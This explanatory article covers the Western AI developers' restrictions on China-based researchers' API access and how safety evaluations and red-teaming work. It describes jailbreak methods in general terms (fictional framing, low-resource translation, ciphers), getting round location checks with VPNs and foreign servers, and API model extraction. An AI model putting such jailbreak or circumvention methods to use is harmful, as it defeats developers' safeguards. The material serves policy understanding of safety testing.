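# Restrictions on China-based researchers' access to Western frontier model APIs

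## What safety researchers need an API for, and who in China does this work

The leading American AI developers do not offer their models in mainland China or Hong Kong. Programmers and researchers normally reach those models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model running on the developer's servers and receive its replies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, extended its own ban to Chinese-controlled organisations anywhere in the world. These rules also apply to safety researchers, so a laboratory in Shanghai that wants to test whether Claude would help someone plan a cyberattack is refused access just like a company that wants to build a product on it.

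"Western" here mostly means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

### What happens in an API call

A researcher opens an account with the developer and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account and lets the developer bill it. The researcher's program sends a request to a fixed internet address, the endpoint. The request contains the key, the name of the model, the text the model should answer and any settings. The developer's servers run the model and send back the reply. Model names often include a date, as in GPT-5.2-2025-12-11, because developers revise their models and another team can repeat a test only on the same version.

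The developer can log the account, the network address the request came from, the time, and the text in both directions. It can use that record to turn away a country or a customer. Logging also leaves a Chinese team's test questions on an American company's servers. The researcher usually sees only text, and nothing in that text proves which model wrote it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding research code that named an official model in its requests but sent them to an undocumented reseller's address.

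GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed models, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Nobody can later withdraw a downloaded copy or see what its owner asks it.

Some Western models are open-weight, and some Chinese models are closed. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for Shanghai AI Laboratory. The seven open-weight models included Google's Gemma 3, and the six closed ones included Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao. Open-weight models can still be hard to run. The version of Gemma 3 they tested has 27 billion parameters, which take up 27 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Kimi K2, from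 the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters and needs a cluster of specialised chips. Many researchers therefore use even open-weight models through an API, though they can choose among hosts.

Researchers can study some safety questions using open-weight models. But a model's refusals depend on how its developer trained it and what filters the developer added, so researchers can learn little about whether Claude's safeguards work by testing Kimi.

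### Evaluation and red-teaming in one example

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, scored by a fixed procedure. Suppose a team writes 100 requests that a model should refuse, such as directions for making a nerve agent or for emptying a stranger's bank account. A program sends each request to the model and stores the reply. A judge, often a second language model with written instructions, scores each reply, say from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for complete and usable help. The result is the average score, and another team using the same requests, judge and model should get roughly the same number.

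Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In the example, the team adds an attack that rewrites each request before it is sent to the model. The attack might present the request as a scene in a novel, translate it into a language that the model's safety training barely covered, or encode it in a cipher. The judge scores the new replies as before. If the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.60, the attack works and the developer has a weakness to fix.

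Testing a single model can take thousands of API calls. StrongReject, a test that the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI runs, covers 31 methods of attack, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Sending 100 requests in their plain wording and again with each attack takes 3,200 calls. Models answer with some randomness, so a careful team repeats each request. Three rounds produce 9,600 replies, and the judge model has to read each one, which brings the total to 19,200 calls, too many to make by hand. If the judge is a closed model, a team without API access can't use it, even to test a model that the team can download.

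Tests of agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, need a program to connect the model to its tools throughout the test. To measure skill at cyberattacks, Liu and colleagues put models in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and set them "capture the flag" challenges, where the model must break into a server and find a hidden string. The model issues a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to generate its next command.

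### How much access a test needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the kinds of access that outside testers can have. The table simplifies that classification and adds the ordinary chat window at the top.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The consumer product, with settings the developer has fixed | Trying out single attacks by hand |
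| API | Automated requests to a named model | Large evaluations, automated red-teaming, tests of agents |
| API with sampling controls or token probabilities | Control over how random the replies are; a view of how likely each word fragment was | More repeatable tests and better estimates of rare behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the model on the tester's own data | Finding abilities that normal prompting misses; checking whether safeguards survive retraining |
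| Early or less-safeguarded access for approved testers | A model before release, without its refusal training, or with its filters off | Finding dangers before the public can; telling inability from refusal |

Seeing token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of API calls a test needs. A model reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens, and it produces each new token by giving every possible token a probability and then drawing one. Suppose a model begins its reply to a certain harmful request with "Sure" once in 500 times. A tester who can see the probability gets the figure of 0.002 from a single call, while one who sees only finished replies needs 500 calls, on average, to observe that reply once.

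The same numbers are useful to a competitor because they can reveal a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Lu's July 2024 article *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* describes how the DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini extracted one complete component of two OpenAI language models through the API for less than $20. So there is a real security argument for limiting the deeper kinds of access, whoever the tester is.

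When the public version of a model fails to give a dangerous answer, testers can't be sure whether it is unable to answer or is refusing. A less-safeguarded "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, helps them tell. Few outsiders get access to such a version, and those who do have it only briefly. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

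*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets timely API access as the minimum for a serious outside assessment, preferably with adjustable settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Deeper access depends largely on the developer's goodwill, but researchers in countries where the developers do business can buy ordinary API access without special permission. The restrictions on China remove this option. Chinese laboratories are as well placed as anyone to study open-weight models. They can fine-tune these models as they like and inspect the calculations inside them, which outsiders can almost never do with a closed model.

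### Who tests models in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, tests AI models for severe risks. Its 2026 report covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. The first edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 models, and all five closed ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For that work the laboratory used OpenCompass, an evaluation platform, and Inspect AI, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute that researchers in China can readily use. Safety is only part of the laboratory's work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American safety institutes, describes its primary aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs.

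Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise for AI safety and governance. It wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai tests with the laboratory. It also runs a monitoring platform, which tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, when it launched in 2025. A second version of the platform followed on 19 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI also works with companies, and wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, a model developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

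Universities do much of the rest of this work. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted 11 key research groups and nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models. Researchers at Tsinghua worked with the financial technology company Ant Group on a security framework for OpenClaw, a popular agent program, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Researchers at Peking University found a flaw that makes the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 generate output endlessly, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai is best known for testing whether models can copy themselves onto other machines.

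China also has government-linked testers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad set of risk tests that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance produced with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk. A Western developer that wanted to open its models to Chinese safety testers would have no obvious single partner, and several of the candidates have ties to companies that compete with it.

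### A barrier with two sides

Some of the restrictions come from American developers. Lu reports that OpenAI never included mainland China or Hong Kong in its list of supported places. API calls from China still often went through until the company moved to block them in 2024.

The Chinese state also restricts access, for its own reasons. Its network filter, the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign websites and services, including Google's. Lu cites a Nikkei Asia report from February 2023 that regulators had told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies not to offer ChatGPT to the public. General rules followed that summer in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA provides in English. They apply to anyone who provides generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. A provider whose service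 could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

Article 20 of the measures covers services from abroad. If a service does not meet Chinese requirements, the internet regulator notifies other agencies, which then take "technical measures" against it. The regulators added this article after the public draft, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a short legal summary. App stores began to act before the measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services because they lacked Chinese licences.

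Article 2 matters more for safety testing because it exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory that queries Claude to see how it behaves, and lets nobody else use the connection, appears to fit that description, so the 2023 text of the measures does not forbid a Chinese group from testing a foreign model. The filtering may still hinder such testing, and the developers' own rules certainly do. If OpenAI or Anthropic admitted a few approved Chinese testers, the measures would probably not prevent it, but a general return to the Chinese market would also need Beijing's consent.

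## Restriction by location: OpenAI's 2024 block

Under a location rule, a developer excludes people based on where they are when they use its service, regardless of their citizenship or who owns the organisation they work for. OpenAI and Google restrict their APIs this way and publish their own lists of the places they serve.

OpenAI's list of supported API locations includes Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places, so any place missing from the supported list is unsupported. Anyone who uses the API from an unsupported place, or offers access to it there, may lose their account. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also reviewed outside services that connect users directly to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

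Google has a similar list for the Gemini API and for AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models. The list includes Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Google suggests that people in unlisted places try Gemini through Vertex AI, part of its cloud business. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that Google told the Financial Times in July 2026 that its AI services were available in Hong Kong. Google may have meant its cloud services, which would explain the apparent contradiction with its list, but the report doesn't specify.

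### How a developer tells where a user is

A developer infers a user's location from the IP address that comes with each request, a number that identifies the sending machine on the internet. Databases match ranges of these addresses to countries, and the developer can reject requests from places that aren't on its list. OpenAI also applies the restriction when people open accounts. Its *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* explains that anyone who tries to sign up or create an API key from an unlisted place gets an error message.

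A user's payment method gives OpenAI a second clue to their location. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who uses a payment method from outside its supported countries. Many online services also verify a phone number at sign-up, and its country code is another clue, although OpenAI doesn't mention phone numbers on that page.

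All of these clues can mislead the developer in both directions.

| Clue | Who can get through | Who may be wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Someone in China who sends requests through a machine abroad | Someone in a supported country whose address the database puts in the wrong place |
| Phone number | Someone in China with a foreign number | A Chinese visitor to London who has kept a mainland number |
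| Payment method | Someone in China with a foreign bank card | Someone in London who pays with a Chinese bank card |
| Data stored in the browser | Someone who has cleared it | A traveller who has returned home from China |

Users usually get around an IP check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer in another country so that the developer sees that computer's address. A rented server abroad has the same effect.

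Wrongful rejections also happen. In 2025 Ashuro, a developer posting on Google's cloud forum, reported that OpenAI had started rejecting calls from servers in Seoul after a period of stable service, although South Korea is on its list. Ashuro suspected an error in matching the IP addresses to a country and planned to move to servers elsewhere. Another developer, uiui123131 (2025), described the same problem with servers in Seoul on OpenAI's forum. People who have gone online in an unsupported country can also still get the error after they return home, and OpenAI advises them to clear their browser's stored data (last row of the table).

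### From tolerated traffic to a block

OpenAI began offering the technology behind ChatGPT through its API in March 2023. At first it enforced its country list loosely. Developers told Lu that they could often call the API from a Chinese address without a VPN, even though OpenAI blocked the same address from the ChatGPT website. Some calls failed, which Lu takes as a hint that OpenAI may have known where they came from. Chen's *Tech war* reports that other developers were already using proxies and servers abroad.

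Around 24 June 2024, developers began posting screenshots of an email from OpenAI. The company wrote that it had detected API traffic from an unsupported region in the recipient's organisation, and that it would take further measures to stop such traffic from 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* notes that the email didn't mention China. unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints from recipients far from China, in supported countries. One had called the API only from a server in the United States and from the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Another wrote that Spain and Switzerland were surely supported, and asked OpenAI which key it meant and where the traffic had come from.

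One developer eventually got an answer and described the search in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*. The developer was willing to cut off the offending traffic but had several projects, each with its own API key, and couldn't tell which key had triggered the email. Another forum member replied that OpenAI didn't give customers a log of individual calls or the IP addresses they came from.

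The developer suspected an app that ran on Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' programs on machines in hundreds of locations worldwide. When someone in China opened the app, a nearby Cloudflare machine probably answered and then called OpenAI from its own address. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that some of the app's traffic before 2 June had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau, and the developer put the share at about 5%. By then the developer had limited the app to visitors from supported countries, but support wouldn't say whether this had solved the problem.

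OpenAI may well have been right about the app's visitors, in which case the developer had unknowingly been offering access in China. But OpenAI had put an organisation's account at risk over traffic the organisation had no way to find. A university laboratory whose members share an account could get the same warning if one of them ran a script from a hotel in Hong Kong.

OpenAI began blocking access on 9 July. Its list of supported countries and regions then had 188 entries and excluded mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other excluded places. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its cloud.

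The American restriction is the main obstacle for researchers in Hong Kong because the city lies outside Beijing's internet controls (Fortune, 2026). The block had less effect on the mainland than the headlines suggested. Brandom (2024), in *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China*, called it the final step in a slow process. The developers Lu interviewed said little had changed except that the exclusion was now official. Many of them hadn't been calling the API from a Chinese address anyway.

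### OpenAI's reason and other people's

OpenAI said little in public. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it didn't support access, but the statement didn't explain why OpenAI chose the summer of 2024 to enforce a rule it had applied only loosely for more than a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) called the motive unclear, and everything else written about the motive at the time was interpretation by outsiders.

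Many commentators linked the block to American policy. The US Treasury had just published draft rules on American investment in Chinese AI. Those rules did not cover API access, but Lu lists several proposals closer to OpenAI's business. The Commerce Department wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and was reportedly planning export controls on closed models. A bill in Congress, the ENFORCE Act, would have given the department power to restrict exports of AI models. OpenAI may have been preparing for such rules. But no government had ordered the block, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* judged that OpenAI was probably acting as a precaution.

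Others suggested security as the reason for the block. A hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal staff forum in early 2023, and in February 2024 the company closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. In May it reported that it had stopped several covert propaganda campaigns. These incidents are weak evidence for the security explanation. API restrictions don't protect a staff forum. The propaganda came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI supports API access in Israel.

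A third explanation was concern about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Lu thought OpenAI might worry about this but found little evidence at the time that foreign adversaries were attacking AI systems through their outputs. Analysts quoted by Global Times also suggested that OpenAI was short of computing power, wanted to avoid the cost of complying with Chinese data laws, or wanted to get rid of companies that resold its technology as their own. The explanation about data laws is hard to believe because OpenAI had never officially entered the Chinese market.

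OpenAI gave a fuller account in July 2026, when the Financial Times asked about its Chinese customers. It said it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It added that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave this reason for restricting by location two years after the block, so it may not have been the company's reason in 2024.

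### Migration offers and what came of them

Chinese model developers immediately tried to win over OpenAI's customers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, offered 150 million free tokens and training courses to anyone who switched. Alibaba's Qwen offered 22 million tokens, according to Lu. Baidu and SenseTime each offered 50 million and free migration help, and Tencent gave new users 100 million. In all, about 10 companies made such offers, according to Global Times' *OpenAI ban expected to spur domestic Chinese LLM development despite short-term impact* (2024).

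If a request and its reply take 1,000 tokens together, Zhipu's offer would cover about 150,000 calls, several times what a large red-teaming test of one model needs. But the tokens worked only with Zhipu's models. A company with a customer-service chatbot could switch from GPT to a Chinese model, perhaps with somewhat worse answers, but a researcher testing whether GPT refuses dangerous requests still needed access to GPT.

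Most commentators in China expected the block to do some harm at first and good later. Zhu Rongsheng, a security expert at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that companies dependent on OpenAI would lose customers and face higher costs, but that the block would push Chinese firms to develop their own models faster. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, also expected faster progress. But many developers on social media doubted that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away, and Lu pointed out that people who put up with VPNs and unstable connections must have thought the American models were clearly better.

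By July 2026, Z.AI and Moonshot had released models that rivalled those of American laboratories, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this progress the block caused. The article attributes it partly to China's embrace of open source, and Chinese companies would have wanted better models anyway. Many customers also moved to local products. In a September 2025 AFP report carried by RTÉ, a lawyer said the groups concerned had already been choosing Chinese AI.

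The hope that China would stop relying on American models has been less fully realized. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, and that a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better American safeguards against distillation. If that is right, one of China's strongest developers was still using the outputs of American models more than two years after the block. Ordinary demand has also continued. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who offer developers in China access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the usual price.

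In 2024, a fund manager in Beijing suggested that Chinese developers could set up branches in countries where OpenAI was available. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they were supplying the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

### The rule applied to three researchers

A student in Beijing might rent a server in Singapore and run a safety test of GPT from there. The requests would pass OpenAI's IP check because they come from a Singapore address. The student would also need a bank card from a supported country. But the student is still in Beijing and, on a natural reading of OpenAI's terms, is using the API from an unsupported place. If OpenAI found out, perhaps because the student once logged in without a VPN, it could close the account, so the test could run for months and then stop halfway. The student would also have to admit to breaking the terms in order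 to describe the method fully in a paper.

A Chinese professor on sabbatical in London is in a much better position, because Britain is on the list and a location rule disregards the professor's passport and permanent post at a Chinese university. Payment could be a problem, since OpenAI blocks users who pay with a card from an unsupported country, so the professor would need a British card or an account paid for by the host university. After returning to Beijing, the professor could no longer repeat the London experiments on the same model, even to answer a reviewer's question. The professor also could not let a doctoral student in Beijing use the London API key, because OpenAI forbids offering access in unsupported places as well as using it there.

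A British researcher who visits Shanghai can lose access, because the block depends on location rather than nationality. OpenAI warns that an account created in a supported country may not work during a trip to an unsupported one. In practice, the result depends on the connection. The hotel's network gives the researcher a Chinese IP address, but a British phone on roaming often sends its data through its home network and so appears to be in Britain. A test already running on a server in London would probably continue.

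A Chinese scholar can test GPT in London but a British scholar can't in Shanghai, regardless of the test's purpose or how carefully the researcher handles dangerous outputs. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) describes customers in Singapore that belong to three companies the Pentagon accuses of links to the Chinese military. These sales are legal because American export controls cover particular organisations and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place. A university group in Shanghai that has no such links and wants only to measure how often GPT refuses harmful requests cannot buy the same access from there.

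## Restriction by ownership and nationality: Anthropic's 2025 rule and the 2026 US order

An ownership rule excludes organisations because of who owns or controls them, wherever they operate. Under a rule based only on location, a Chinese company can buy API access through a subsidiary in Singapore. OpenAI and Google accept some such customers, but Anthropic has barred them since September 2025.

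When Anthropic published *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it already barred companies based in China from using its services, but it wrote that some still got access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It therefore extended the ban to "companies or organizations whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it doesn't offer its products. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic's main argument was that the Chinese state can compel such companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services, even when they operate abroad.

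ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the groups that stood to lose access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), said no major American AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. An Anthropic executive estimated the effect on revenue at the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Cook thought the move would raise the question of whether other developers should do the same. OpenAI and Google hadn't imposed a similar ban by July 2026.

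### How to count an indirect stake

A direct stake is easy to check. If a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a firm in London, the London firm is over the limit. An indirect stake runs through at least one other company, and there are two common ways to count it.

Suppose the Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of a small firm in London that tests AI models. American investors own the rest of both. One method multiplies the stakes:

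0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The Shanghai company has a 36% economic interest in the London firm, which is below the limit, so the London firm could use Claude.

The other method traces control. With 60% of the votes in the holding company, the Shanghai company can decide how the holding company votes its own 60% of the London firm. It can therefore choose the London firm's directors, so under this method the London firm could not use Claude. A longer chain widens the difference between the two methods, because it reduces the economic interest without removing control. After four links of 60% each, the Shanghai company's economic interest is only about 13%, but it still has control.

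Multiplying can also be the stricter method. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 45% of the London firm directly. The Singapore holding company owns the other 55%, and the Shanghai company has only 40% of the holding company. An American investor has the remaining 60% and decides how the holding company votes. Multiplying now gives:

0.45 + (0.40 × 0.55) = 0.67

The Shanghai company has a 67% economic interest in the London firm, but the American investor can outvote it.

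Anthropic's 2025 statement doesn't give a method for counting indirect stakes, but its general test is control, with majority ownership as one case. The London firm in the first example, the 60% chain, is under Chinese control, so the ban covers it even if its indirect Chinese stake is only 36%. Some news coverage left out the control test. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), for instance, describes a ban on majority-owned companies.

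The second example is less certain. According to EconoTimes, either a majority stake or control was enough to exclude a company under the policy as it stood in November 2026. The restriction would therefore not cover the London firm if Anthropic multiplies stakes, but probably would if it follows control. The US Treasury's published sanctions rules address the same problem by testing each link in the ownership chain separately. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company and that company owns half of another, the Treasury treats both as sanctioned, although multiplying the stakes gives only 25% for the second. Anthropic doesn't have to use this method, but many American compliance lawyers will be used to it.

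Under Anthropic's 2025 statement, whether a company counts as Chinese depends on where its owner has its headquarters. A Singapore company wholly owned by ByteDance is therefore excluded, because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. If companies were classified by their shareholders instead, ByteDance might not count as Chinese, since it has said that global investors own about 60% of it.

Individual owners are harder to classify. The 2025 threshold mentioned only companies as owners, while summaries of the 2026 policy also include people. EconoTimes describes the owners as people or organisations in unsupported regions, but *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes them as being from those regions. The difference would matter to a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a testing company there,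 since this person is from China but lives elsewhere. The policy doesn't mention citizenship, so residence seems the better reading, but a cautious founder would want Anthropic to confirm it.

### The policy of November 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a revised usage policy that would take effect on 12 November. The announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and included a section on Anthropic's supported regions.

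The day before the policy took effect, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off people who worked for Russian companies abroad. Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported-regions page and found them identical. The restriction on employees abroad was therefore at least six months old, although many of those affected seem to have learned of it only in November.

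Like a location rule, the policy excludes people who are physically in an unsupported region. It also excludes companies registered there, along with their employees in other countries, and companies elsewhere in which owners from those regions have a controlling stake. The employees' citizenship makes no difference, according to *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

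The Belarusian news site Charter 97 gives the example of a software developer who lives in Poland, where Anthropic offers Claude, but works for a company registered in Belarus, where it doesn't (*Сотрудникам белорусских компаний запретили работать с Claude даже за границей*, 2026). The developer may not use Claude for that job. The article describes the restriction as applying to work for the company, which suggests that the developer could still use Claude privately.

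The same reasoning affects the Chinese professor on sabbatical in London. OpenAI's location rule lets the professor test GPT there, but testing Claude as part of the professor's permanent job at a university in China would still break Anthropic's policy. The professor has a better case for using Claude if the host university runs the project and provides the account. However, many visiting researchers work for both institutions at once and name both on their papers, and the published summaries of the policy don't cover that situation.

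The regional policy covers the API, the Claude apps and the models that cloud platforms and authorised resellers provide, Charter 97 reports. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the policy part of the contract for businesses that use the API. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to limit, suspend or end a user's access even if it only suspects a violation of the Usage Policy.

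Ownership is much harder to check than location. A developer can look up an IP address automatically for every request, but tracing a chain of shareholders requires company records from several countries, and some of those records aren't public. Anthropic hasn't explained how it will establish users' links to excluded companies, according to Charter 97. It does review the ownership of some corporate customers, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account bans. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company stepped up its detection of indirect Chinese access in the summer of 2026.

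Kommersant reports that Anthropic also linked its stricter approach to its coming share sale and the need to remove revenue from customers who broke the regional policy. According to 袁, Anthropic's prospectus attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. 袁 calculates this as $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. That total includes every kind of violation, from fraud to spam, and 袁 is guessing that Chinese users account for a good part of it.

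### Universities and non-profits

Anthropic's 2025 statement applies to "companies or organizations". It doesn't mention universities or non-profits, but both are organisations in the ordinary sense, and the statement makes no exception for research. A university in Beijing is therefore excluded just as a company there is. Its ownership doesn't matter, because the university itself is in an unsupported region.

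The ownership rule matters more for research organisations outside China. For example, Xiamen University, a Chinese university, runs a campus in Malaysia. That campus is controlled from China, so on a plain reading Anthropic's policy excludes it despite its location.

Most non-profits have no shareholders, so the 50% threshold can't apply to them and only the control test does. A safety institute in Singapore, for example, might get 80% of its budget from a foundation in Shenzhen. If the foundation appoints two of the institute's seven board members, it can't outvote the others. If it appoints four, it controls the institute, and it would still do so if it supplied only 10% of the budget.

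A donor with no board seats can still have great influence if the institute would close without its money. Anthropic didn't specify in its 2025 statement whether such dependence counts as control. An institute in this position would do well to get a written answer from Anthropic before starting a long series of tests, since it could otherwise lose access halfway through.

### Identity checks and Chinese passports

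Anthropic began checking the identity of some users in April 2026. It may ask for a government ID and a selfie, and access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can trigger a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). An outside company, Persona, runs the checks and stores the images. Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies of the images, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

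A passport is poor evidence of whether Anthropic's policy applies to someone. It shows citizenship, which the policy doesn't mention, but not where the holder lives or who owns the holder's employer. A residence permit would be better evidence of location, and a Chinese citizen in Paris could normally provide one.

In October 2026, several Russian citizens complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that one of them paid for Claude and was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar closures. Anthropic wrote to one of them, citing "a large number of signals" of a policy violation without specifying what the user had done wrong.

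Chinese users have given conflicting accounts. EconoTimes reports that some passed the check with a Chinese passport and continued to use Claude. One user had a Chinese passport accepted but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November, when the new policy took effect, and then lost the account.

These accounts are hard to reconcile with an automatic ban on Chinese passports, since some holders passed the ID check and kept their accounts. But Anthropic might still treat a Chinese or Russian passport as one warning sign among several, and close an account when there are others too, such as an earlier login from an unsupported region. This would explain why people with the same passport got different results. It would also mean that a Chinese researcher abroad was more likely to lose access than a French colleague who used Claude in the same way. Anthropic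 had not confirmed that nationality caused the Russian closures when Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) appeared on 30 October.

The evidence consists of user posts, most of them anonymous. People who lose an account are more likely to post about it than people who pass a check, and some posters may have left out details such as a trip to Shanghai or a shared account. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts had been closed after them.

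Anthropic seldom reverses a ban. According to 袁, it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. These figures cover bans for all reasons, and many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who never expected to win an appeal. Still, a doctoral student whose account is banned by mistake can't count on getting it back before a deadline. 袁 also describes a user in China who had kept an account for more than a year, always prepared to lose it because of their location. Anthropic eventually closed it because its system misidentified the user as a minor.

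### Restriction by nationality

A nationality rule excludes people because of their citizenship or immigration status, wherever they live. It can deny access to one researcher while allowing it for a colleague who shares their office at the same university.

American export law already contains a rule of this kind. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send some goods and technology with both civilian and military uses to certain countries. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same designs to China.

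The rule doesn't apply to foreigners who have permanent residence (a "green card"), refugee status or asylum in the United States. For everyone else, the rule goes by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. A similar rule for "deemed re-exports" covers foreigners in other countries. For example, a British company that holds controlled American designs may need an American licence to show them to a Chinese employee in London.

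Deemed-export rules were written for technology and source code, not for API access to AI models. A user who sends Claude a question gets text back, while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. That text may include controlled technology, such as a working design for a restricted device, but using the model is not in itself a transfer of controlled technology. A government that wants to keep foreigners from using a model at all therefore has to restrict access itself.

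### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the United States briefly restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. The government restricted it and the related Claude Mythos 5 in a letter of 12 June. Anthropic then shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The government sends its letter, and a shutdown for all users follows |
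| 26 June | The government clears part of the access |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

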